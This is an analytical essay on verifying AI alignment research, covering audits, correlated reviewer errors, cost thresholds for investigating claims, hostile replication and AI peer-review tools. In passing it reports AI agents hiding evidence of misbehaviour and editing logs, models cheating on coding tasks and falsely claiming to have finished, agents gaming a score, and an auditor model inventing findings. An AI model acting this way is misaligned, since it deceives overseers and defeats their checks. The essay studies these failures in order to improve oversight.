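METR secured the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't recompute the estimate, but they can see how much they are taking on trust. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR could state that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Without such statements, readers could not tell whether the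 conclusions depended on redacted information.

Access to the underlying numbers can matter even when the published claim is correct. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version it had shared with METR, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

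A checker would pass the public sentence, because 1.97 is less than 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, a criticism that only someone who had seen the private version could make.

Even if the logs had to stay private, an auditor with access to them could publish a list of the claims it had recomputed and whether each one matched. When the developer makes a claim, it could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. An auditor who arrived months later could use the fingerprint to confirm that the logs hadn't changed since then. VeriLoop uses such fingerprints to freeze the files it audits.

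A fingerprint can't show that the logs were accurate in the first place, which is a growing concern when AI agents run the experiments. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as other critical security infrastructure. If an agent can edit both its paper and its logs, it can write 12 percent in each, and they will match even if the figure is false. The comparison is only informative if the logs come from software that the agent cannot change.

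## Errors in alignment research that consistency checks cannot find

An alignment paper's conclusion can be wrong even if its logs are genuine and every number follows from them. Training may really have cut a model's deceptive answers on a test from 30 to 12 percent. The model may have become more honest in general, or only on the kind of question in the test, and the code, data and logs would look the same either way. To tell the two apart, someone has to judge what the test measures.

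In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI-run alignment research could go badly wrong at this point. They imagine a developer that uses each generation of AI agents to study the next and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They ask how this assessment could be confidently wrong even if the research agents themselves are not scheming.

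### From a proxy to a false assurance

Alignment research relies on proxy measures of alignment because a developer can't safely test directly whether a powerful model would cause a disaster. The developer would have to give the model the chance to cause one. Researchers who try to make models more capable have an easier time because they can usually measure what they want to improve.

Deciding what a proxy result implies about alignment is a "fuzzy" task, one with no clear criteria for a right answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as recognising a bus in a picture, which people agree on even though few could define exactly what makes a picture show one. Bowkis and colleagues put many research judgements in a harder group, where people make systematic errors. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that most nineteenth-century physicists believed in without good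 evidence. Physicists eventually dropped the idea because experiments contradicted it. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an overly optimistic assessment if it leads to the release of a dangerous model.

This premise has the least direct support. The history of physics shows that experts can be wrong together for decades, but not how often alignment researchers misjudge a result. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about a research proposal, suggests measuring something close to this rate by giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs, without warning them, and seeing whether they notice. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

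If human judgement is flawed, training on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a model's research drafts contain 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90 percent of one half and 10 percent of the other, so they catch 50 overall. If training removes exactly those 50, then 45 of the 50 that remain are the kind reviewers usually miss. Equally good reviewers would now catch only 9 of them, or 18 percent. The research would have fewer errors, but a clean review would be much weaker evidence that it is sound.

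AI agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Much evidence shows that current models make errors and misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task 29 percent of the time. But they write that people can catch many such errors fairly easily today, so errors that escape human review are still mostly a prediction.

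The last premise is that the results people combine are independent. Suppose ten papers each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming, and all rely on the same theory of how a model's persona shapes its behaviour. The chance of scheming starts at 50 percent, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is false, and the papers would then have looked equally reassuring for a scheming model, the chance of scheming is about 9 percent. No number of further papers based on the same theory can bring it below that.

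If an argument combines the results of ten papers and wrongly treats them as independent, an auditor could check every paper and find nothing wrong. Relying on a few key papers would make the results easier to combine, but a person or an agent would have to choose the right papers.

### Objections to the argument

Giving each AI-generated paper less weight doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. Critics have replied that people will know this research is unreliable and discount it, so the likely result is that developers waste a lot of effort and learn little from thousands of papers, not that they become falsely confident. That seems right about sensible readers. But if each paper lowers their estimate of the odds of scheming by only a quarter instead of a half, ten papers still bring the estimated chance down to about 5 percent, and forty bring it to about 1 in 100,000. Agents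 can easily write forty papers, and if all of them depend on the doubtful theory, the true figure is still about 9 percent.

Another objection draws on how engineers verify physical systems. They list the situations that matter, such as combinations of weather, traffic and sensor faults for a self-driving car, and measure how many the tests cover. Alignment researchers could do the same for a model's tools, users and degree of supervision. An auditor could then check a coverage figure instead of relying entirely on a vague judgement. But this would not establish that the tests measure alignment, or help if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test.

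AI might also develop a theory of alignment from the ground up instead of only testing its successor. Proofs would be much easier to check than safety assessments. But someone would still have to judge whether the theory's assumptions hold for a real model, much as someone has to judge whether a Lean statement matches the theorem in a paper.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies, neither of which works well enough yet. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill transfers to hard ones, but nobody can confirm that it has without being able to judge the hard tasks. Developers could also break a hard judgement into parts that people can check, for example by having two AIs debate it, but the answers to the parts must still be combined, which brings back the problem of correlated evidence.

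### Auditors that miss the same errors

If research by similar models is correlated, so are audits by similar models. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 9 percent. If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 30 percent and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, where r is the correlation between their misses:

share missed by both = 0.3² + r × 0.3 × 0.7

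If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same 19.5 percent. Replacing the second with a reviewer that misses half of all errors, but independently of the first, would lower that to 15 percent. A developer choosing a second auditor should therefore check how many of the first auditor's misses each candidate catches, since a weaker model may catch more of them.

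Even unrelated reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. In Litvak's test, all eleven systems missed the same seven omissions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models from Hugging Face's data and 71 from HELM, another collection of test results. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. In the larger set, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. Two closely related models from Meta agreed on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

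More accurate models also agreed more in their errors. A developer that switches to better auditors may therefore gain less from having several. Using a different company's model helps, but perhaps only modestly. We can't take a value for r from these figures, because giving the same wrong answer to a test question differs from overlooking the same flaw in a paper.

The problem is worst when one model is both author and auditor. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in its research, checks its own work and fixes 70 of them. An auditor that also catches 70 percent of errors, but whose misses are independent of the author's, would catch 21 of the remaining 30. The author model itself would probably catch very few, since it has already overlooked them once. A related model whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the author's would catch about 10. All three auditors would catch 70 percent of the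 errors planted in a test, which is a reason to test auditors on the mistakes the author model leaves in its own work.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In an alignment study published in August 2026, for example, Chen and colleagues assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten alignment failures. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU. They then saw the scores, but never the test questions, and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

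For each failure, the agents optimised a score that combined three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of the shares of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark. If a method achieves 80 percent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53 percent but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring a benchmark. This matters because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

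According to Chen and colleagues, the best methods scored between 26 percent for sycophancy and 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), with 82 percent for deception. Anthropic gives 85 percent for deception in its own summary, possibly because it averaged different runs. A program could easily find this sort of discrepancy, but it couldn't determine whether either number means the model became more honest.

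#### The AI-run audit

For a test closer to real conversation, the researchers used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model questions another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a scenario for each failure, talked to the trained model for one, three or five turns, and then graded the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and at almost every length.

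That is good evidence that the training changed more than the models' answers to benchmark questions. Chen and colleagues chose which method to audit using a separate benchmark, hidden from the agents, and did not use Petri to select anything. The audit scores therefore don't have the upward bias that comes from picking the best of about 150 noisy results.

But the audit and the benchmarks defined each failure the same way, because the auditor was instructed to elicit the behaviour that the benchmarks measure. The researchers defined deception as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. A model that misled people with carefully chosen true statements could do well on both the benchmarks and the audit.

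The study also used Claude models to propose the methods, approve the code, compare it with the write-ups, conduct the audit and grade it. If these related models share a blind spot about what counts as manipulative, none of these steps would reveal it. There is no direct evidence that they do, and the models being trained mostly came from other companies. Repeating the audit with another company's model as questioner and judge would be an easy way to check.

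Chen and colleagues argue that their task avoids the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The benchmark does show objectively whether the score rose, but people still had to decide that each benchmark was a good measure of its failure, partly by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses per benchmark. Chen and colleagues call their tests proxies and limit their results to measurable failures. Their success therefore isn't evidence against the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, which is about the judgements that such a study takes as given.

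#### Side effects that passed the check

The study's check for damage to a model's general abilities could miss a real problem. The researchers rejected a method if the model's score on mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following fell by clearly more than chance would explain. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count.

Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, so every method passed the check. But if the methods had no effect, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000, or somewhat higher because some of the comparisons share a starting model. Chen and colleagues describe the check as ruling out a collapse, not as showing that abilities are unchanged. A reader who saw only that all ten methods had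 passed would think the methods did less harm than the scores suggest.

Their figure for cheating has a similar limitation. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. The figure includes only cases that a monitor flagged and Claude Opus 4.8 then confirmed, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

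#### When the audit becomes the target

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This time the agent optimised the Petri score itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released after full alignment training.

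The result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than the earlier audits. Petri was no longer an independent test, because the agent had spent 60 hours searching for training data that raised the Petri score. The comparison may also favour the agent if Anthropic's normal training addresses problems that Petri doesn't measure. Finding out how much of the improvement is real would require a new audit, preferably with a different auditor.

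AI auditors also have weaknesses. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it based on how concerning its findings were, it learned to invent alarming ones. Rewarding it for identifying planted behaviours also failed, because it learned to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, and training had to include harmless models to keep false positives low.

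False negatives may be harder to remove through training. Rosu and Wang cite a recent test, AuditBench, in which the auditing systems that developers use largely failed against models trained to resist them. Petri's clean results for the small open models are more reassuring, because nobody had trained those models to hide anything from an auditor.

### The price of a missed error

Whether to investigate a doubtful claim depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C be the cost of a needless check on a sound claim, and M the extra cost of missing an error instead of catching it. If the probability that the claim is wrong is p, then:

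expected cost of investigating = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of not investigating = p × M

Investigating is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent, and 50 of every 51 investigations at that threshold will find nothing.

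The psychologists who objected to statcheck in 2016 were mostly thinking of the burden of needless checks, since a misreported degree of freedom left uncorrected in an old paper rarely hurt anyone. Acting only on flags that are at least 90 percent likely to be right treats a needless check as nine times as bad as a missed error. That may be reasonable for typos in old papers, but it would be reckless for a claim that a developer is using to justify a release.

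Suppose a safety assessment contains 500 claims, each with a 3 percent chance of being wrong. Investigating all of them would find about 15 errors and involve about 485 needless checks. If missing an error is 50 times as bad as making a needless check, finding 15 errors would justify up to 750 needless checks. The audit is therefore worth doing, even though about 97 percent of the investigations find no error.

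The same threshold shows why correlation between auditors matters. The table covers a hypothetical case in which 10 percent of claims are wrong, each of two auditors misses 30 percent of errors, and neither flags a sound claim.

| Relation between the auditors' misses | Errors both miss | Chance that a claim both passed is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9% | 1.0% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 19.5% | 2.1% |
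| Identical | 30% | 3.2% |

With a 2 percent threshold, a claim needs no further check after two independent auditors have passed it. If the two auditors miss exactly the same errors, the claim does need another check, and a developer that assumed independence would stop too early.

The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, and the figure of 50 is invented. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, point out that such a threshold is optimal when the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 claims given a 2 percent chance of error are wrong. Some miscalibration is unavoidable in practice. If an auditor puts the chance of error at 1 percent when it is 4 percent, the developer will skip the check and accept an expected loss of 2 × C to avoid spending 0.96 × C.

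If an investigation finds an existing error only with probability s, the threshold becomes C / (C + s × M). With s at 50 percent and M still 50 times C, the threshold rises from about 2 to 3.8 percent. Investigators who almost never find an error may become careless, which lowers s further and makes each investigation less worthwhile. Occasionally planting an error among the claims would help keep them alert and show how large s is.

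### Replication by people trying to break the result

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of conduct for the field. Under one of its eight principles, researchers who make a major safety claim should commission at least one independent, hostile replication, in which a second team tries to break the result instead of confirming it.

A hostile team would choose its own test, whereas rerunning the code repeats the original test and so can reveal a coding error or a lucky result but not a bad proxy. For the study by Chen and colleagues, the team might use another company's model as the auditor, look for deception through true statements, or train the models further on other tasks to see whether the improvement lasts, which the original researchers did not test. This would not cost much. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model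 fees, at the roughly $4 an hour per agent that the study reports, and testing a single finished method should take far less work than the original search.

For claims about unreleased models, Navaie suggests letting vetted replicators examine sensitive material under agreed terms, with a public record of what the developer has withheld and why. Under the code, claims also need more evidence when more depends on them. Exploratory work needs little beyond clear labelling of conjectures. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs independent replication or adversarial testing, and a claim used to justify deployment must meet all eight principles. M in the threshold is larger for such claims, so they are worth checking at a lower probability of error.

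In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external adversarial testing of its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie also coded the papers alone. The measure is unfair to new papers, which can seldom cite replications of themselves, and it excludes later replications. The result still suggests that alignment researchers rarely arrange outside checks before they publish.

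The proposed scoring rules are less strict than the principle. A paper can earn full marks without a hostile replication if outsiders have tested it adversarially in a structured way, or if its authors released materials for such testing and can show that someone used them. This is probably a sensible concession in a small field, but it means a paper can get full marks even if no other team has tried and failed to refute its claim.

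Replicators can also share the authors' assumptions, especially if they come from the same small field and use the same models. In the example of ten papers based on one theory, ten successful replications that accepted the theory would leave the chance of scheming at about 9 percent. One replication that tested the theory could lower that chance much further, so it would be a better use of the same effort.

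Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could show how well these methods work. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of its own agents. Because the organisers would know where the errors were, they could compare ways of reviewing the papers and list the kinds of error each one misses.

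## How journals and conferences introduced checkers, and how researchers responded

Within months of the dispute over the PubPeer reports, a psychology publisher was running statcheck on papers before publishing them. The program still flagged some correct results, but authors could now fix or explain a flagged result before readers saw it. Computer science conferences have since introduced AI reviewers in several ways, and some measured how authors and reviewers responded.

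### Statcheck before publication

Statcheck's developers opened a free web version on 26 September 2016, about a month after the first PubPeer reports. Until then, people had to run the program in R. *New web app spots statistical errors in academic papers* (2016) recommended the app to researchers who wanted to check a paper before submitting it, and to journals that wanted to assess submissions.

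An author uploads a paper to the statcheck website and gets back a table of the results it found, with any inconsistencies marked. The site advises the author to go back to the statistical software and find out which of the three numbers needs correcting. Nuijten said in *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, an Association for Psychological Science podcast interview, that the site doesn't save the papers, which matters to anyone with unpublished results.

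Some researchers adopted statcheck quickly. Two days after the German Psychological Society published its letter, Anne Scheel tweeted that she had checked her first co-authored manuscript on her phone while brushing her teeth. In 2018, Nuijten counted more than 8,000 downloads of the R version and 23,000 visits to the website. By then, two leading psychology journals had made the program a standard part of peer review.

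PsychOpen (2017), a European open-access publisher, announced that it had run statcheck on every accepted research article since the start of that year. It asks authors to correct all inconsistencies before publication. Because the check comes after acceptance, a false flag should not keep an article from being published. PsychOpen acknowledged in the announcement that some of the flags on PubPeer were false, but it didn't explain what authors should do if statcheck flags a correct p-value.

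Nobody knows how many journals now use the program. Nuijten said in the interview that a few editors do, but she keeps no list, and editors who start using it usually don't tell her.

#### Whether the journals' papers improved

*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two journals that had adopted statcheck, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The study covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 results, from before and after the first two adopted it.

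Inconsistencies and decision inconsistencies both fell much more steeply in the journals that used statcheck. Nuijten and Wicherts had registered their analysis in advance, so they could not pick a favourable one after seeing the data. They call the result "preliminary support" for using statcheck in peer review.

The support is only preliminary because statcheck may not have caused the whole difference between the journals. In a hypothetical example, if inconsistencies fell from 10 to 4 percent of results in the statcheck journals and from 10 to 8 percent in the others, the extra fall would be 4 percentage points. Those 4 points would measure statcheck's effect only if the two pairs of journals would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody assigned the journals at random, and editors who care enough about reporting errors to adopt statcheck may also introduce other reforms, such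 as stricter data-sharing rules. With only two journals in each group, one such reform could account for much of the difference, however many articles the study included. Some of the fall could also come from researchers moving results into tables, where a program is likely to miss them.

Statcheck probably caused much of the fall in errors, because it flags the same errors that became rarer, and most take minutes to fix. A journal could test this properly by running the program on a random half of its submissions.

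### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Computer science conferences were under more pressure to try automation because they were struggling to find enough reviewers. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people.

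Google built its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to help authors find their own mistakes before they submit. As Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, PAT divides a paper into parts that each cover one theme, such as theory or experiments, and assigns more computing time to the harder ones. AI agents examine each part with the whole paper available for context. Another agent then merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches Google to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist.

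Running one model many times would be simpler. But in an example from Jayaram and colleagues, each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10 percent chance of including a critical one, so someone would have to read about 100 comments for each critical error found.

They tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from the SPOT collection, which had 29 errors in equations or proofs. PAT found 26 of the errors (89.7 percent), while a single request to the same model found 16 (55.2 percent). With so few errors, PAT's true detection rate could be from about 73 to 98 percent. The errors are public knowledge, so the model may have learned about some of them in training. The test did not measure how often PAT flags errors that aren't there.

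#### What authors thought of it

In November 2025, Google offered PAT to authors submitting to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and in January 2026 it did the same for ICML. Only the authors saw the feedback. The two trials covered more than 4,700 papers and used an older Gemini model than the SPOT test did, so the 89.7 percent result from that test doesn't apply to the version these authors had.

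Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that authors had opted in for more than 80 percent of the papers submitted to STOC by the end of the trial. Authors could then fill in a survey.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92% |
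| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 93% | 91% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 56% | 65% |
| Had a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | not reported | 31% |

At STOC, 44 percent of the authors who responded did not consider PAT's feedback mostly factual, but only 3 percent would not use the tool again. If the same people answered both questions, at least 41 percent wanted to use it again even though they didn't consider its feedback mostly factual.

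This makes sense for private feedback on one's own work, because an expert can often dismiss a mistaken comment quickly, and a single good comment can save a paper. One author reported that PAT had found an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the team had missed for months, and that fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages.

Authors chose whether to answer the survey, and those whose papers PAT had rescued had more reason to. There were only about 18 responses for every 100 papers. But even if PAT found no serious error in any other paper, the answers imply that about 270 papers, nearly 6 percent of the total, had a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix. (This assumes that each response was about a different paper.)

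The most common complaints were that PAT got dates wrong or had outdated knowledge, misread PDFs, and declared correct proofs wrong. Google has since improved the tool's search and its reading of PDFs. Jayaram and colleagues are also working on the mistaken objections to proofs, but regard them as a problem with any system built on a language model. An author who gets a mistaken objection loses some time rereading the proof. If the objection went to a referee who had no time to check the proof, the paper could be rejected.

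#### Deep Review

On 14 October 2026, Google opened the tool to the public as Deep Review. Buntz (2026), in *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*, reports that the tool had by then given feedback on more than 15,000 manuscripts in trials. NeurIPS and ICLR had joined STOC and ICML in offering it to authors, always separately from peer review. A review takes 10 to 20 minutes, and the tool attaches each comment to the passage it concerns.

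Nika Haghtalab, a NeurIPS programme chair, said at the launch event that AI has made it easier to write papers that look polished but have little substance. She hopes that early feedback will help authors fix weaknesses and save reviewers time. Jayaram and colleagues point out that the feedback could also make reviewers' work harder, because a weak paper is more difficult to recognise once its obvious mistakes have been removed.

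### AI reviews at AAAI-26

The AAAI conference made AI reviews part of its official review process. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on OpenAI's technology that wrote a review of each of the 22,977 papers in less than a day. The system examined each paper in five stages, including checks of its evaluations, correctness and significance, then criticised and revised its own draft. The organisers read the early results for 30 percent of the papers before they let the system continue. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing, which was worth less than a dollar per paper.

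Each AI review was clearly labeled and contained no score or recommendation. It did not replace a human reviewer. Committee members read it alongside at least two human reviews when deciding which papers would advance to the second phase. Authors could reply to the AI review only if their paper advanced, so those rejected in the first phase could not point out its mistakes.

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Of the respondents, 54 percent found the AI review useful and 20 percent did not. On average, they rated AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in identifying technical errors, where AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make wrong or unhelpful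 suggestions.

Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI review had found a concern that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

That last figure could mean that the AI reviews did little harm or that they did little good. People can't report an influence they didn't notice, and because AAAI gave every paper an AI review, it had no comparison group to show whether the reviews changed decisions.

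The survey was also voluntary, and few of those most affected took part. Authors sent in 575 responses about the AI reviews of 22,977 papers, and area chairs, who help decide which papers to accept, sent in 12.

Respondents knew which review came from the AI, so their ratings may partly reflect their opinion of AI in general. King and Worthington cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which two editors, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI reviews above the human ones on five of seven criteria. But they also cite a comparison covering 119 *BMJ Open* articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

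In written comments, people complained most often that the AI was poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance. Some feared that its reviews would mislead the people making decisions, or that human reviewers would lose their skills. Many objected in principle that using AI, however accurate, undermines the trust and human effort that give peer review its value.

### Private advice to reviewers at ICLR

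The strongest evidence that researchers act on an AI's advice comes from ICLR 2025, because the organisers randomly chose which reviews would receive AI feedback. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe an AI agent that commented on reviews instead of papers. It looked for vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks and questions already answered in the paper.

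About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the agent sent suggestions that only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see. The reviewer could ignore them, and they played no part in the decision on the paper. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent pointed out that the paper had a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

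Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received advice, compared with 9.4 percent of those in the control group. The comparison slightly favours the agent, because it sent no advice on 2,692 reviews that it classified as good enough already, and reviewers probably had less reason to revise those. Across all 22,467 reviews selected for advice, the rate is 22.4 percent if nobody revised the ones that received none. That is still 13 percentage points above the control group.

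Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. The reviewers who wrote them had all adopted more than 60 percent of the suggestions they received, so the result may not hold for lighter revisions. Papers whose reviewers got advice were accepted slightly more often (32.3 percent, compared with 30.8 percent), but chance could explain the difference.

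The agent's designers worked hard to avoid annoying people. One step deleted petty comments, and automatic tests blocked the advice for another 829 reviews. The agent could correct a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage, so it rarely did. It must have missed many real misunderstandings, but that is a reasonable tradeoff when the advice is optional and a few bad suggestions could lead reviewers to ignore the rest. Even with these precautions, reviewers adopted only about 12,200 of nearly 70,000 suggestions.

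### What made researchers accept a checker

These cases differ in who sees the output first, whether it includes a verdict on the paper, who decides what to do about it, and whether outsiders can inspect the tool.

| | Who sees it first | Verdict | Who decides | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| statcheck reports on PubPeer | Authors and the public together | None | Authors and readers | Code is public |
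| statcheck website | Author | None | Author | Code is public |
| statcheck at PsychOpen | Publisher, then author | None | Publisher and author | Code is public |
| Paper Assistant Tool | Author | None | Author | Google has described the design |
| AAAI-26 | Committee members, then authors | None | Committee members | Prompts are public, the model is not |
| ICLR 2025 | Reviewer and programme chairs | None | Reviewer | Code is public, the model is not |

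Of the possible reasons researchers trust a checker, seeing its output privately first has the best support. Statcheck drew protests when its reports went to authors and the public at the same time, but seems to have met little resistance as a private check before publication, even though the program had hardly changed. This isn't a controlled comparison, because authors choose to use the website or submit to a journal, whereas nobody asked the psychologists whose papers Statcheck checked in 2016. Having a choice may matter as much as privacy. The PAT trials fit either explanation, since the feedback was both private and optional.

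People may accept a checker more easily if it gives no verdict. Respondents at AAAI had the least confidence in the AI's judgement of a paper's importance, which a score would have to include. But none of the six tools gave a verdict, so comparing them can't show how people would have responded to one. Jayaram and colleagues also note that human verdicts are unreliable. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on 23 percent of them, whereas they would have disagreed on about 35 percent if they had accepted papers at random.

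All six tools also left the decision to a person, and the same problem applies there. AAAI respondents worried that an AI review could mislead the people who decide, so a human decision may not reassure everyone. A conference could test both features, for example by adding a score to a random half of its AI reviews.

Letting people inspect a tool doesn't seem to be enough to win their trust, and authors will use a tool they can't inspect. Anyone could read statcheck's code in 2016, but its reports still caused a dispute. Most STOC authors tried PAT although they could not inspect it. Statcheck's openness was still useful, because critics such as Schmidt could work out why it had flagged a correct result, and the developers could fix some of the faults that people reported.

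#### Tools run by companies

Companies now run or supply many of these tools. The Alignment Journal's planners report that Springer Nature ran a screening program on nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025. They also report that publishers seldom reveal how such programs work. In October 2026, Springer Nature and Google DeepMind announced they were developing an AI assistant for peer review, according to Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026).

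There are good reasons to be wary. Google, which built PAT, also surveyed its users and published the results. The Alignment Journal's planners knew of no systematic, independent comparison of commercial AI review services. Authors also have to hand over unpublished work, so AAAI used a contract that barred storing papers or using them in training.

It is less clear how much this wariness affects what researchers do, because none of the trials compared a company's tool with an independent one. The high uptake at STOC suggests that Google's involvement put few authors off, but those who took part were getting free, private help with their own proofs. An alignment researcher might feel differently about a journal using Gemini to review a paper that criticised Gemini. An editor could reduce that worry by using another company's model for such papers.

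### The Alignment Journal's plans

The Alignment Journal plans to show AI findings to its editors first. The system would look for serious problems, such as a mathematical mistake or an unreliable inference, that an editor can verify by reading a short quoted passage instead of trusting the model.

If the flags prove accurate, the journal may return flagged papers automatically, before an editor reads them. Authors would get an explanation and could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems. The planners acknowledge that this moves work from editors and reviewers to authors, which they consider justified only if the problems are "consistently real, significant, and the authors' responsibility".

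Reviewers would also receive an AI report, which costs about $30 per paper, but only after submitting their own. The journal wants to prevent anchoring, in which reviewers start from the AI's opinion and adjust too little. The drawback of the delay is that reviewers may have to return to a paper if the AI report includes something they missed. At AAAI, committee members could read the AI review before deciding on a paper, and nobody can tell how much anchoring took place.

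The Alignment Journal opened to all submissions in October 2026. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, list a workflow assisted by language models as one of its three main innovations, along with paid reviewers and published review summaries. The journal's home page advertises the payments and summaries but doesn't mention AI checks. The journal has listed four papers under review, each still needing at least one reviewer. Riedel, one of the managing editors, expects editors to reject weak submissions by hand at first and is unsure how soon they will need automated tools.

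AI checks can help with only part of the editors' job. The Alignment Journal judges papers on correctness, insight and value to other researchers, and the AAAI survey suggests that AI reviewers are much better at finding technical errors than at judging importance. The journal's full board of senior editors hears appeals, which could help authors whose papers are returned by mistake.

#### Testing the automatic return

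Suppose the journal receives 300 submissions in a year and 60 have a serious flaw. Its AI check detects 70 percent of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones.

| | Seriously flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to the authors | 42 | 24 | 66 |
| Passed to an editor | 18 | 216 | 234 |
| Total | 60 | 240 | 300 |

Editors would benefit because only about 8 percent of the papers they receive would be flawed, down from 20 percent. But 24 of the 66 returned papers, more than a third, would be sound. Their authors could resubmit after rereading the paper and confirming that they had considered the criticism, so they would lose time but could still publish. Researchers with flawed papers could give the same confirmation without fixing anything.

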